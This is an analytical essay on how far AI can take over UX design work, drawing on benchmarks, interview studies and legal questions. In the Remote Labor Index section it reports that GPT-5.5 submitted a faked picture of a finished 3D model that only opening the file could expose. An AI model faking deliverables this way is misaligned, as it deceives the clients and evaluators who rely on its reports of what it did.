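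There is good reason to expect the cost of checking to matter. Developers improve a model by letting it attempt a task many times and rewarding the better attempts. Every attempt must be graded, so expensive grading means fewer attempts. Customers also pay for checking each time they use the model, and this cost is the c in the clinic's sum. Frey and Osborne made the related point in 2013 that computers do relatively well where the criteria for success are measurable and easy to evaluate.

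If Nielsen is right, AI will become able to handle the clinic's design questions in roughly the following order. Software can check in a second whether the text contrasts enough with its background. A person can check in ten minutes whether the prototype works. It takes several days of testing to find out whether patients can complete a booking, and months to find out whether the app reduces missed appointments, since flu season can distort the figures. Nobody may ever know whether the clinic should have spent the money on another receptionist.

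The theory has a weak point in the word "result". For design, Nielsen cites a benchmark by Aman Rusia and colleagues at Kombai, which sells AI design tools. The best models met 99% of the criteria in its 160 briefs, and human designers met 98%. But it is much easier to check a screen against a brief than to check whether the brief was any good. Similarly, a judge can rate an interview transcript for depth in a few minutes, but it takes much longer to learn whether the patients' explanations were true. AI may master the part of a task that is easy to check well before the part that is hard to check, and customers may not notice the difference.

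Human designers' work is also hard to check. The clinic has no quick way to verify a designer's definition of the problem, so it relies on the designer's past projects and on being able to complain afterwards. AI suppliers could build a similar record, perhaps faster, since one model may work on thousands of projects a year. Clients have reason to rely on trust when work is hard to check, and for now most of them trust people.

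### The timetable to 2030

Nielsen predicts that in 2026 AI will draft screens for an expert to revise, and that in 2027 it will produce variations within a design system, a company's library of approved parts and rules. He expects it to run whole studies in 2028 and predict usability problems in 2029. By 2030, when he expects superintelligence, he predicts that AI will beat people at every UX task with a checkable result. The 2026 prediction fairly describes what designers do with Figma's agents today. The later ones are guesses, and the last depends on a much larger forecast about AI in general.

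Nielsen leaves people two jobs, agency and persuasion. Agency means deciding what is worth doing, and persuasion means getting the team to agree to it. Until recently his list also included judgement, which Silicon Valley calls taste. Nielsen (2026) removed it in June in *UX Roundup*, arguing that within a few years AI will know more than people about what works and what is profitable.

The same newsletter describes a survey by Jaime Rivera and Marianna Russi of 217 designers in 43 countries, in which 71% reported spending significantly more time evaluating and curating AI output than creating original work. If Nielsen is right about taste, AI will also take over the evaluating and curating it has pushed these designers into.

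Nielsen, in *Design Changing from Artifact-Production to Intent-Shaping*, tries to reserve part of judgement for humans by separating taste from opinion. Taste is the ability to pick the best of several designs, and he thinks AI will do that well because much of it is pattern matching over past work. Opinion is a view about what deserves a user's attention and what a company should refuse to make. A model with good taste could choose the best of forty reminder messages for the clinic, while someone with an opinion would say that patients already get too many messages.

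His reasons for keeping agency and persuasion human concern who has the right to decide and whom colleagues prefer to listen to, and have little to do with ability. People want things because they evolved to, he argues, and AI has no such drives, so it will do as people tell it. He accepts that AI already writes more persuasively than people do, but he is thinking of a person in a room with senior managers, and he holds that "being an animal is the only way to charm other animals". He even expects AI to surpass people at analysing how a design fits an organisation, but he thinks people's contributions to the meeting will still count for more.

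Nielsen may be right about both, but his argument for agency is too quick, because a system doesn't need desires of its own to make decisions. The clinic's manager could tell an agent to reduce missed appointments and let it choose the project. The agent would then be deciding what is worth doing within a goal the manager set. The manager decides how much to delegate, and could delegate a great deal even to a system without ambition.

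### Does design need empathy or what empathy finds out?

Many designers who say AI "cannot" do a task point to its lack of lived experience. *Human Strategy In An AI-Accelerated Workflow*, a Smashing Magazine article by a designer with more than twenty years in the field, makes this case well. AI can describe frustration, but no model has lived through "the quiet rage of a broken form", worried about handing over private details or felt ashamed of being confused by a screen. On this view, empathy in UX is an embodied understanding of human vulnerability.

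Even if no current model feels any of this, that prevents AI from doing the task only if the task requires the feeling. To make a good reason-for-visit form, a designer has to know which things patients hesitate to type and what wording helps. Empathy is one way to learn this, but the form will be just as good if somebody else learns it and writes it down.

Cerejo, a designer, describes redesigning a tablet app for a food company's sales representatives. After rounds of video interviews, he went to a Walmart with two of them and learned things the interviews had missed. They were juggling several devices and printouts, and they had to use the app in a dimly lit walk-in freezer. The story is an excellent argument for visiting users, but the visit gave him information, and his team around the world used it without having stood in the freezer.

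The Smashing Magazine article has a similar story about a fraud-alert system. The designer came to understand customers' troubles by talking to the staff who dealt with them, and the article concludes that no AI could reach this knowledge because it was in the staff's heads. But an AI interviewer could also question the staff, and an experiment could test whether they would answer it as freely as they answered the designer.

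If design did require lived experience, many designers would lack it too. A healthy thirty-year-old designing the clinic's form has never been an eighty-year-old with failing eyesight waiting for test results. Designers do research because their own experience is a poor guide to other people's, and Cerejo reminds them that "you are not the user". Taken strictly, the argument implies that patients, and perhaps receptionists, are better qualified than designers, so a clinic that accepted it might ask some patients or receptionists to direct the agent.

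Defenders can reply that the difference is one of degree, because the designer has at least been ill, embarrassed and confused by a form, and can use that experience to understand the eighty-year-old in a way no model can. This is plausible, and it turns the argument into a prediction that people will be better than AI at guessing how other people behave. Nielsen made that prediction in 2025. He ranked simulated users last because of what he called the embodied cognition gap, meaning that AI has no physical experience of getting around the world and so misses subtle, context-dependent behaviour. He expected quick progress only on reactions that people largely share, such as which of two designs they find more attractive.

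Early evidence fits his view fairly well. In Nielsen Norman Group's *Synthetic Users vs. Human Respondents* (October 2026), AI-generated respondents led to the same conclusion as a survey of 604 people but gave far fewer distinct answers. Unusual answers often matter most to a designer, since the patient who can't use the form at all is unlikely to be typical. Still, researchers can measure this shortfall in quality, and it could shrink.

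Empathy may also make designers care what happens to users, but caring isn't enough to protect them. The Smashing Magazine article warns that an AI told to maximise engagement will do so regardless of harm, and that someone has to be able to say "We could do this, but we shouldn't". Its examples include infinite scroll and addictive reward loops, but human designers, who presumably had empathy, built those because their employers wanted them. Protecting users takes a regulator or a person with the authority to refuse, and a clinic can give that authority to anyone.

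Some patients want to talk to someone who understands, and for them that understanding is part of the service. Their preference can keep people doing the interviews even if an AI interviewer learns as much.

### Who owns a design and who answers for it

Governments license doctors and architects but generally let anybody design a logo or an app, so the law seldom reserves a design task for a person. It influences design less directly, by determining who owns a design and who pays when one does harm.

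American copyright protects only human authorship. A federal appeals court confirmed this in March 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, where the applicant had named an AI system as the sole author of a picture. Two months earlier, the US Copyright Office had considered the more common case of a person using an AI tool, and concluded that prompts alone do not give the user enough control over the result to be its author. The user can still hold copyright in whatever they drew or wrote themselves, and in the creative way they selected, arranged or altered the AI's output. Britain's 1988 copyright act does protect computer-generated works with no human author and assigns the copyright to whoever arranged for their creation, though the government has consulted on removing that rule.

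An American company that wants to stop competitors from copying its illustrations therefore has a reason to pay someone to rework the AI's output. The clinic's reason is weak, because the Copyright Office doesn't register the layout or general look of a website, whoever designed it, and a business gets trade mark rights in a logo by using it, without needing an author. The person who reworks the output also doesn't have to be a designer. Copyright gives some clients a reason to keep a human in the process, but it doesn't show that AI can't do the work.

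Responsibility for harm is a stronger reason. Suppose the clinic's form doesn't work with a screen reader, or a badly placed button leads a patient to cancel an important scan. The Americans with Disabilities Act places its duties on businesses that serve the public, including medical practices. The European Accessibility Act, which has applied to many consumer products and services since June 2025, places its duties on the companies that make or provide them. The EU's 2024 product liability directive counts software as a product and holds its manufacturer liable for injuries that defects cause.

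Buying an AI tool doesn't remove these duties. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission announced that accessiBe, which sells an AI tool for website accessibility, would pay $1 million to settle charges that it had misrepresented what the tool could do.

The Smashing Magazine article argues that AI makes designers more accountable, because they can no longer blame bad work on a lack of time or tools. This is reasonable as an ethical point, but an employee who draws a faulty screen rarely pays the damages. The employer does, and can choose who inspects the screen. How much inspection is worthwhile depends on how much a fault could cost. In a hypothetical case, a $120 check pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a $50,000 claim by more than 0.24 percentage points. The clinic would pay for that check on the cancellation button, but probably not on the page of opening hours.

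### Will buyers pay more for human work?

People seem to value pictures more when they believe a person made them. In a 2023 study, Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues showed people AI-generated images, some of them randomly labelled as human work. Participants rated the images with the human label higher, including for how much they were worth. Because AI had made all the images, the label alone accounted for the difference. In experiments with almost 3,000 people that year, Horton, White and Iyengar found that participants marked down art labelled as AI-made even when they could not tell it from human work. They did so even when they believed that a person and an AI had made it together, so designers who disclose that they use AI may find their work valued less.

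These experiments concern art, and the participants gave ratings without having to buy anything. Someone choosing an illustration for a wedding invitation may care who drew it, but patients opening a booking app don't know who designed the screen. The client does know, but also saves money by using AI.

Clients may care more about whom they deal with than about who produces the design. Frey and Osborne expect automation to go furthest where a relationship is purely transactional. They report that Amazon gave big brands such as Nestlé a human account manager and used AI for small contracts that might not otherwise be worth the time. Design work may divide the same way. A hospital group spending a million dollars on a new patient system will probably want to meet the people responsible for it, while a corner shop that needs a menu by Friday may prefer not to meet anyone.

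## How well AI produces interfaces and graphics

Researchers have tested AI most thoroughly on the middle of the clinic's list, from sketching the flow to building the prototype. Most of the useful tests date from autumn 2026 and cover models that designers can use today. They show where AI fails at making things, which bears on premise 2. They also help to estimate p, the chance that someone has to start again, and c, the hours of briefing and checking, in the clinic's sum.

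### Drawing screens in Figma

FigmaEval is the test closest to an interface designer's daily work, because the AI agent has to produce an editable Figma file. Huang and colleagues started from 84 designs that people had posted publicly on Figma. AI software listed what each design contained, and professional designers corrected the lists and turned them into briefs. The brief for a burger-ordering app, for example, requires a product page with the rating, the preparation time and a spice scale from mild to hot. The agent also gets the brand's colours and fonts, the pictures and some basic parts such as a button, but not the original layout. It has 90 minutes to draw all the screens for a job. Each job has about nine screens, and the whole test has 783.

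Three AI models marked each finished file against 22 criteria, such as whether people can find the main action quickly and whether related information sits together. Separately, professional designers looked at pairs of files for the same job, without knowing which models had made them, and chose the better one. These are five of the eleven models:

| Model | Score on the 22 criteria | Designers' blind comparisons won (ties count half) |
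|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.7% | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 85.7% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 81.9% | 60% |
| Kimi K3 | 78.4% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 68.4% | 14% |

Opus 5.5 was both a contestant and one of the three markers, but the designers also ranked it first. The markers and designers preferred the same file in 77% of pairs. Agreement fell to 66% when the markers gave an overall score without using the criteria.

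FigmaEval has no human score to compare with the 86.7%, so the figure doesn't show how close AI comes to matching a designer. Every job began as a finished human design, but Huang and colleagues did not mark the originals. A careful human design might score close to 100%, because a marker gives full marks on a criterion when it finds no concrete problem, but this is a guess. The scores also leave out some outright failures, because files with missing or blank screens had to be corrected or redone and pass a check before they were marked.

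Models differed more on screens where design decisions interact. A welcome screen usually has one message and one button, which leaves little room for models to differ. On a dashboard or a payment page, making one thing prominent makes something else harder to find, and parts that look reasonable separately can make a confusing page together. Layout scores ranged from 55% to 88% across the eleven models, a wider spread than for any other group of criteria.

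Two files can also look equally good but differ a lot in how easy they are to edit. GPT-6 Astra scored slightly higher than Opus 5.5 on layout, but 70% against 86% on file organization, which covers clear layer names and sensible grouping. In an app for finding local guides, Claude Sonnet 5.5 put each guide's languages in one named group, which an editor can move as a unit. DeepSeek V4 Flash drew a similar-looking section but left the text and bars ungrouped, so an editor would have to select every piece separately. A client who only looks at a picture of the screen won't notice this, but the designer who inherits the file will spend extra hours editing it.

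Designers who inspected the files repeatedly found pictures that did not fit and left large gaps, images covering text, charts that contradicted their own figures, and long content squeezed into one screen. Huang and colleagues searched the markers' comments for such faults and counted excessive empty space in 70% of runs, contradictory data or logic in 68%, misalignment in 65%, overlapping elements in 55% and cut-off content in 54%. A run counts if the fault appears anywhere in its nine or so screens, and the figures include the weakest models, so they do not mean that 70% of screens were bad. But the best models made such mistakes too. GPT-6 Astra drew a loyalty card with a count of four out of eight rewards earned next to eight identical cups, and a carousel whose "previous" and "next" arrows both pointed right.

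Training can reduce faults like these. Huang and colleagues damaged good Figma screens in 20 ways, recorded a stronger model repairing them, and used 1,485 of these recordings to train a small open model. Designers then compared the trained and untrained versions on new jobs, preferring the trained one in 90 out of 100 comparisons and the untrained one in two. The faults are therefore cases of AI doing the task worse rather than being unable to do it.

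### A single page against human designers

In *Design Creativity Bench*, Rusia, Bhole and colleagues (2026) gave the same briefs to fifteen AI models and to human designers. This is the Kombai benchmark that Nielsen cites for his theory about verification. It has 80 tasks, each written for two kinds of business, for a total of 160 briefs, and every model designed one web page per brief. One brief asks for a mortgage application form for a lender called Hearthline and comes with 18 yes-or-no criteria. For instance, the purchase price must appear as exactly $420,000, and any loan amount shown must be $336,000, the price less the down payment.

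Opus 5.5 met 99.2% of the criteria across its designs, GPT-6 Astra 99.1% and the human designers 98.0%. The weakest of the fifteen models met 93.4%. The best models evidently include what a brief asks for about as reliably as people working under time pressure, though a lead of one point means little. Opus 5.5 took a median of 13 minutes and $1.56 per page, close to the $2 fee in the clinic's example.

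The criteria leave out some things a client cares about. They cover whether the form has a field for annual income, but not whether a nervous first-time buyer would finish the form. When designs failed, the most common reasons were a missing control for a step mentioned in the brief (33%) and sample figures that did not add up (26%).

### Finding the faults

An agent in Figma takes screenshots of its own work and corrects what looks wrong, so its results depend partly on how well it can see faults. In *ScreenProof*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this skill in AI models by adding faults to phone interfaces. They changed one thing in a page's code, such as making a label run off the edge or giving one button square corners among round ones, so they knew exactly what was wrong and where. They showed the models 2,765 screenshots, 607 of them with nothing wrong, and asked for a box around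 every fault.

No leading model found design faults reliably. Gemini 4 Argon found 38% of general faults, such as overflowing text, and 41% of elements that clashed with their page's style. Opus 5.5 found 49% of each kind, but it reported faults on 62% of the clean real screenshots and 82% of the clean AI-made ones, and somebody has to review those false alarms. One of the researchers checked 481 test items by hand and found 85 mislabelled, though leaving these out barely changed the scores.

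Models do better when they can read the page's code, much as an agent can read the structure of a Figma file. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol the code and a screenshot for 85 pages with one style fault each, without telling it what was wrong, and it repaired 95% of them. It also altered 12% of the pages with no fault. When the researchers told it the true fault, it repaired the same 95% and left the clean pages alone. These faults were easy because the right corner or colour was visible elsewhere on the page.

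Sun and colleagues trained a much smaller model on their own damaged pages. It reported faults on only 2% of the clean real screenshots and 9% of the clean AI-made ones, at about four cents per thousand pages, but it missed three quarters of the style faults. A team could still use it to decide which pages a person should look at first, which would lower c, although nobody has yet measured whether it saves designers time.

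### From one page to a whole project

A company that rebrands needs a logo, packaging, posters and a presentation that match. Ren, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested agents on sets of files like these in *Design Anything, Design at Scale*. Their 228 tasks cover 19 fields, including graphic design, brand identity, packaging and interfaces, but also architecture and fashion. Each task asks for 6, 14 or 24 files. A requirement such as a product's name counts as met only if it is right in every file where it should appear.

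On the 24-file tasks, OpenAI's agent Codex, running the model GPT-5.6 Sol, delivered over 97% of the files but met only 68.9% of the requirements. Small error rates can produce this gap. An agent that gets a detail right in 98% of files will get it right in all of twenty files only about 67% of the time.

Ren and colleagues then ran the same model inside their own software, which keeps the requirements in a record outside the model, feeds the chosen design into later files as an input, and sends the agent back to work until every file exists. With this software, GPT-5.6 Sol met 91.9% of the requirements on the 24-file tasks. Across all project sizes, the rate rose from 70% to 98% in brand identity and from 77% to 94% in graphic design and advertising, but barely changed in interface design (91% to 92%). The model could evidently already draw well enough, and much of what went wrong was project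 management, which ordinary software corrected.

Twelve professional designers also made 1,019 comparisons of complete sets of files without knowing which system had produced them. Asked which set they would hand to the client, they chose the new system's over Codex's in 70% of comparisons. But the researchers built the winning system themselves. No human studio took part, so the results show which of the two AI systems the designers preferred but not whether a client should hire either one.

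In a stripped-down version of this study, a run ended whenever the model stopped working, and six of 19 runs delivered less than half of their files. Three of the six had stopped to ask for approval of a direction or of an expensive next stage. A human designer would do the same, and the client would answer. Scores from tests in which nobody answers therefore understate what an agent can do with a person available.

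The hardest test of this kind is the *Remote Labor Index* (2025), which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built from real freelance work. It has 240 projects in 23 fields, including graphic design, video, architecture, web apps and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts the total at more than 6,000 hours of professional work. Human evaluators compare the AI agent's work on each project with a paid professional's finished version and decide whether a paying client would accept the agent's work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the main score as the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

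At the launch in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. By July 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Part of the rise came from the set-up. According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, a second agent now plays a demanding client, opens the files, checks them against the brief and sends them back. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on a project, against $50 for the others. It attempted only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls interrupted the evaluation, but it would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed all the rest. The 16.1% figure is probably out of date, since Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, including the two that lead FigmaEval. It also covers all 23 fields, not just design.

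The 16% figure is far below the 99% that models score on a single page, for several reasons. One is that a page gets partial credit, so missing one of 18 criteria still earns it 94%, whereas a client accepts or refuses a project as a whole. Errors also accumulate across pages. Sun and colleagues had two AI judges look for general defects in 64 phone pages that a leading model had generated, and the judges found them on 11% to 14% of pages. If one page in eight has a defect, and defects occur independently, a nine-screen app will have no defects only 30% of the time.

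Task length can't be the whole explanation, though. In programming, AI tends to do worse on tasks that take people longer, but 新智元 reports that this pattern did not hold on the freelance projects. The projects involve 72 file types, many of which need professional software to open and judge. In one 3D modelling job, GPT-5.5 submitted a faked picture of the finished model, and only someone who opened the model itself could tell. The Center for AI Safety tried AI judges as a cheaper substitute for people, but they overrated GPT-5.5 by a factor of nearly three and Opus 4.8 by a factor of about two and a half. FigmaEval's 86.7% also comes from AI judges, which is a reason to trust it less than the designers' votes.

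With a 16% success rate, p is 0.84, so by the clinic's rule AI saves labour only when briefing and checking take less than 16% of the time the job takes by hand. The median project takes a professional 11.5 hours, which leaves the client about 1.8 hours for briefing and checking. The projects are also worth $600 on average, and the agent may cost a quarter of that. These figures somewhat understate the agent's value, because a designer can often reuse parts of a rejected project. They suggest that in mid-2026 it was worth giving an agent parts of a project while keeping a person in charge of the whole.

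### Designs that look alike

Clients can see failures such as rejected projects and faulty screens, but similarity between designs is harder for them to notice because they usually see only one. To measure it, Rusia and colleagues needed a numerical score for how alike two pages are.

Their software cuts each page into blocks, such as a navigation bar, a table or a panel. An image model turns a picture of each block into a list of numbers, so that blocks that look alike get similar lists. The researchers trained a further step to ignore changes that leave the design the same, like new wording or another colour theme, and to react to changes of structure, such as a missing or reordered part. The software then pairs up the blocks of the two pages, and leaves a block unpaired if nothing on the other page resembles it enough. The result is

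layout similarity = (sum, over the pairs, of the smaller weight × the pair's similarity) / (the larger page's total weight)

where a block weighs more if it is large and visible without scrolling. The software compares the colours separately. Overall similarity is 90% layout and 10% colour, and a pair's distinctiveness is 1 minus that.

Two invented booking pages for the clinic each have a total weight of 1. Both have a navigation bar weighing 0.2, and the bars have a similarity of 0.9. Both have a list of appointments, weighing 0.6 on one page and 0.5 on the other, and the lists have a similarity of 0.8. The first page has a panel of opening hours and the second has a calendar, and these don't match. Layout similarity is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.58. If the colours have a similarity of 0.5, overall similarity is 0.57 and distinctiveness is 0.43.

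The measure is about as reliable as a person. When three reviewers judged which of two pairs of pages was more alike, the score agreed with their pooled choice 82.5% of the time, and the reviewers agreed with one another 85% of the time. The main results are these:

| Measure | What the number compares | AI models | Human designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | Designs for the same brief: for AI, two models from different companies; for humans, a human design and a model's | 0.592 | 0.764 |
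| Creative range | Two designs for the same goal in two kinds of business | 0.581 | 0.902 |

The models produce similar designs even though the brief leaves room for variety. For example, Rusia and colleagues took a clinic administrator's screen for assigning staff access rights, fixed the colours, menus and components, and still counted 51 different structures that a competent designer could defend.

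There are reasons to doubt the size of the human lead, however. All the researchers work for Kombai, which sells AI design tools and could gain from a finding that the general-purpose models' designs all look alike. The human designers also adapted published designs from libraries such as Behance and Kombai's own gallery, which the models could not do, so part of the difference between their work and the models' may come from those published designs.

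In the originality row, the human figure measures how far the human designs are from the models' designs, not how much human designers differ from one another. It could still have been high if every designer had adapted the same Behance page. Designs can also score well on originality by ignoring the brief. In an extended ranking, a weak model called Seed 1.6 Flash beat the humans with an originality of 0.810 while meeting only 73.7% of the criteria. The human result is impressive because the designs were both good and different from the models' designs. Of the 33 models in that ranking, none that met at least 90% of the criteria scored above 0.675 for originality.

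The creative-range comparison is the least fair of all. It compares one model's designs with each other, whereas the human designs came from several people, and the study did not measure how much one designer repeats from job to job. The human figure of 0.902 is higher even than the 0.811 between one model's designs for two unrelated tasks. Human designers may have that much range, but two people starting from different references would produce much the same number. Asking one designer to do both versions of a brief would show which explanation is right.

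These objections don't undermine the finding that different models produce similar pages from the same brief, and that a single model mostly repeats its previous page when the business changes. GPT-6 Astra had the highest originality of the fifteen main models but the lowest creative range, at 0.472, which amounts to using one distinctive style for every business.

A client wants the screens within a project to look consistent. FigmaEval rewards this, and Opus 5.5 scored 93% for consistency between screens. Similarity between different clients' designs is a problem, though more for some clients than others. Patients will not mind if a clinic's booking page looks like their dentist's, but a new drinks brand that looks like its competitors has wasted its money.

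### A default or a lasting limit?

The figures apply to a client who types a brief and accepts the first result. Rusia and colleagues did not ask the models for variety, left the randomness settings at their defaults and started a new session for each design, so no model could see its earlier work. Whether this sameness protects designers depends on how hard it is to remove.

Prompting alone may not make AI designs as varied as people's. Rusia and colleagues summarise earlier studies of text and computer code in which researchers reworded requests, told models to be creative, showed them their previous answers or raised the randomness of their output. The gains in variety were often small, and even the larger ones left individual models less varied than people. But those studies did not test interfaces, where a user can ask for something much more specific than "be creative".

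How far training could help depends on the cause, which researchers dispute. Most blame a late stage of training, which developers could change, in which they reward the answers people prefer and so teach the model to give safe ones. Fortier, Chen and West, in a 2026 paper that Rusia and colleagues cite, suspect the earlier and more basic stage in which a model learns to predict the likeliest next piece of text, which would be harder to change. The problem persists in newer models. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, originality rose from 0.587 to 0.646 but creative range fell from 0.505 to 0.472, and the same pattern appears between versions 4.6 and 4.7 of xAI's Grok.

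Those developers may not have been trying to reduce the sameness, however. If Nielsen is right that AI masters whatever is easy to verify, they could use a numerical score for sameness to train models to produce more varied designs. They would also have to reward quality, or they would get more models like Seed 1.6 Flash. The problem looks solvable, although Rusia and colleagues measured the sameness without trying to train models to reduce it.

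The easiest remedy for sameness is direction from a person. Someone who wants the clinic's access screen to start from roles instead of people can say so in one sentence, and the agent will draw a different page. Reference pictures also work, though the agent doesn't always follow them. When Ren and colleagues supplied pictures of an object that the design had to show, 71% of the comparisons between Codex's output and those pictures showed the same object, as did 79% with the researchers' own software. If direction is enough, sameness is better evidence that somebody has to know what to ask for than that AI cannot design. That person need not be a designer by title.

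Companies usually give this direction as brand rules, and AI models follow some companies' rules better than others. Sun and colleagues had AI generate phone pages in eight design languages, which are sets of rules that give one maker's apps a consistent look. One page in five failed a check against the maker's published rules. All the pages for Apple's iOS 26 and Google's Material 3 Expressive passed, but only 57% of those for Honor's MagicOS 11 did. Three AI judges recognised the intended brand on 34% of the pages overall, and on all of the Material ones.

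Part of the problem is that the models judging the designs have as little knowledge of MagicOS as the models generating them. On questions drawn from the official guidelines, leading models answered 91% to 99% correctly for Material but only 14% to 32% for MagicOS, where guessing would give about 19%. The check against the rules is also imprecise. The makers' own screens scored only 7.4 out of 10, and leading models' copies of those screens scored between 6.9 and 7.7.

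It is still plausible that models reproduce a brand's style about as well as its maker has documented it in public. Apple and Google publish long guidelines, while Honor publishes little. A company with unpublished rules can write them into a file for the agent, as Figma already allows. A clinic with no style of its own has nothing to put in the file, so it will get the model's usual design until someone there decides how its pages should look.

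## How well AI studies users and judges designs

Every test of AI-drawn screens starts from a brief, and someone has to find out what belongs in it. At the clinic, that means interviewing patients, analysing what they said and defining the problem. Once there is a prototype, someone has to watch patients use it and decide what to change. Designers usually name these tasks when they say AI can't do their job. Researchers have now tried AI on most of them, though with smaller samples than the drawing benchmarks and often with models that are now outdated.

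### Interviewing users

The most careful comparison of AI and human interviewers comes from market research. For *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026), Deng, Liu and colleagues worked with a North American building products company to ask homeowners how they choose windows and doors and what they think of the company's brand. GPT-5.1 interviewed one group, professional moderators who charge about $300 an hour interviewed another, and a third group recorded answers to fixed questions with no follow-up. After each answer, GPT-5.1 read the transcript so far and a list of things to find out, then either asked a follow-up question or moved on.

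| | AI interviewer | Professional moderator | Fixed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 139 | 24 | 154 |
| Cost per interview | $33 | $163 | $33 |
| Minutes the participant spoke | 8.1 | 11.3 | 4.3 |
| Themes covered on how people bought, out of 9 | 7.3 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Depth of those themes (1 = bare mention, 4 = rich detail) | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Customer needs found in 24 interviews | 112 | 109 | 76 |
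| Customer needs found in all interviews | 238 | 109 | 188 |

A customer need here is a benefit the person wants, such as confidence that new windows will lower the energy bill. The AI found about as many needs per interview as the professionals did. Twenty-four AI interviews cost about $800, compared with $3,900 for the human ones.

The totals in the last row are less reliable. An AI model extracted needs from the transcripts and software merged similar ones, but the ten most common still include "affordable replacement", "a cost-effective solution", "cost-efficient replacements" and "being assured of cost-effectiveness", which most people would call one need. More interviews produce more rewordings of the same need, so the comparison at 24 interviews is fairer. Deng and colleagues also recruited the human-moderated group separately. Those participants had to book a time and turn up, so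 they may have been keener to talk.

Software that scores emotion in speech rated participants as more positive, energetic and assertive when they spoke to a professional interviewer than when they spoke to the AI. With the AI, they sounded the same as people answering fixed questions. The AI also worked only from the transcribed words, so it could not notice a hesitation or a change of tone. At the clinic, it would miss a patient going quiet before saying why they cancelled an appointment, and that silence may be important.

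AI interviewers seem to ask more questions than human interviewers but listen less. Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, randomly assigned 41 university students to a text chat with either an AI or a trained but non-expert interviewer. The AI asked more than twice as many questions and drew out about 65% more text, but only participants in the AI group skipped questions. Nielsen describes a MeasuringU experiment with 20 participants in which people had 34% of the talking time with an AI moderator and 64% with a human. An interviewer who keeps asking questions instead of waiting will cover many topics but is less likely to hear something nobody had thought to ask about, though neither study tested this.

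People interviewed by AI make similar complaints. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), 19 of 66 respondents found the questions too generic, 19 found the interviewer insensitive to their answers and 18 wanted more depth. A speaker in a conference talk on Conffab reported that all 14 participants in a study compared AI with human moderation without being asked to, and none described the AI as the better conversation. Several valued the convenience, though, and some felt less pressure without a person watching them search for words.

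It's hard to say what this implies for the clinic, because windows are a less sensitive topic than health. Patients might tell an AI things they would hide from a person, or they might refuse to discuss their health with a machine. The software engineering paper advises against relying on AI interviews alone for sensitive topics. But the evidence suggests the clinic could use an AI interviewer for thirty short interviews about how people book appointments and lose little of the content.

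### Analysing what they said

After the interviews, a researcher usually gives each answer one or more short labels, called codes, and then groups the codes into broader themes. In inductive analysis, the researcher develops the codes from the answers instead of using a list drawn up beforehand. Bergmann, Gheorghiu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis*, had GPT-5.4 and five people do this with 903 answers from a European survey of PhD students. The questions covered topics such as money, well-being and barriers to moving abroad.

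The AI and the human coders might use different words for the same group of answers, so Bergmann and colleagues compared the groupings with a measure called the adjusted Rand index. Suppose a researcher sorts ten patient comments into two piles of five, one about opening hours and one about privacy. An AI sorts them the same way, except that it puts one comment about opening hours in the privacy pile. Ten comments make 45 pairs. The two sorters agree about a pair if both put its comments together or both kept them apart, and here they agree on 36 pairs, or 80%. Random sorting into piles of those sizes would produce agreement on about 50%, so the index removes that part:

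adjusted Rand index = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

That gives (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or about 0.60. Identical sorting scores 1, and random sorting scores about 0.

Agreement between GPT-5.4 and the human coders averaged 0.61 on codes, about the same as in the example with one stray comment, and 0.54 on themes. It varied widely between questions. Agreement on codes was 0.85 for the catch-all "anything else" question but only 0.35 for the question about how to improve students' finances. The two questions with the most answers had the lowest agreement, so weighting the questions by their number of answers lowers the average for codes to 0.56.

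Only one person coded each question, so nobody knows how well two people would have agreed. Bergmann and colleagues give a human figure of 0.68, but it measures how well one person's themes matched the same person's codes. GPT-5.4 is as good as a colleague if two researchers would also have scored 0.6 against each other, but not if they would have scored 0.9. All the human coders said the AI's results reflected their own and supported using it on the rest of the data. This is encouraging, but they were looking at finished results that already seemed sensible.

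The model agreed with people less on themes than on codes, and themes matter more to a designer because a team acts on them. Counting how many patients mentioned the phone line is clerical work, but deciding that complaints about the phone line, the opening hours and missed appointments are all one problem comes close to defining what the app is for.

### Spotting usability problems

In a usability test, a researcher watches someone try to complete a task and notes what goes wrong. MeasuringU, a UX research firm, had four of its researchers watch a six-minute video of a person trying to book a restaurant table on OpenTable. One researcher had over 40 years' experience and the others had less than a year. ChatGPT and Gemini reviewed the same video four times each.

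The researchers found nine problems between them. For example, the site dropped the participant's choice of sushi when they typed "Denver" into the search field. ChatGPT found five of the nine and Gemini four, but only after MeasuringU pooled all four runs. One of ChatGPT's runs found none of the nine.

The models also listed eleven problems that none of the four researchers had. According to ZURB's *AI found one real bug*, MeasuringU later checked these against the video and judged one to be real, seven to be false alarms and three to be events that never happened. In the real one, the participant had pressed Ctrl-F to search the page for "sushi", a sign that the cuisine filter had failed them.

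Someone has to separate the one correct claim from the ten false ones. Watching a six-minute video is quicker than checking eleven claims against it, but with forty hour-long sessions, even a list that is half wrong could save a lot of time. AI models that inspected screenshots had the same weakness, as many of the faults they reported were on pages that had none.

Human researchers also disagree with each other, so a mismatch with one person's list isn't necessarily a mistake. *Is What You See What You Get?* (Sauro, Atkins and colleagues) describes this "evaluator effect" as well established. MeasuringU calculates agreement by dividing the number of problems both reviewers found by the number found by at least one of them. Agreement averaged 66% among its four researchers, compared with the 47% it gives as typical for people. The researchers' agreement averaged 36% with Gemini and 19% with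 ChatGPT. The comparison slightly favours the humans, because the most experienced of the four also decided which problems were real.

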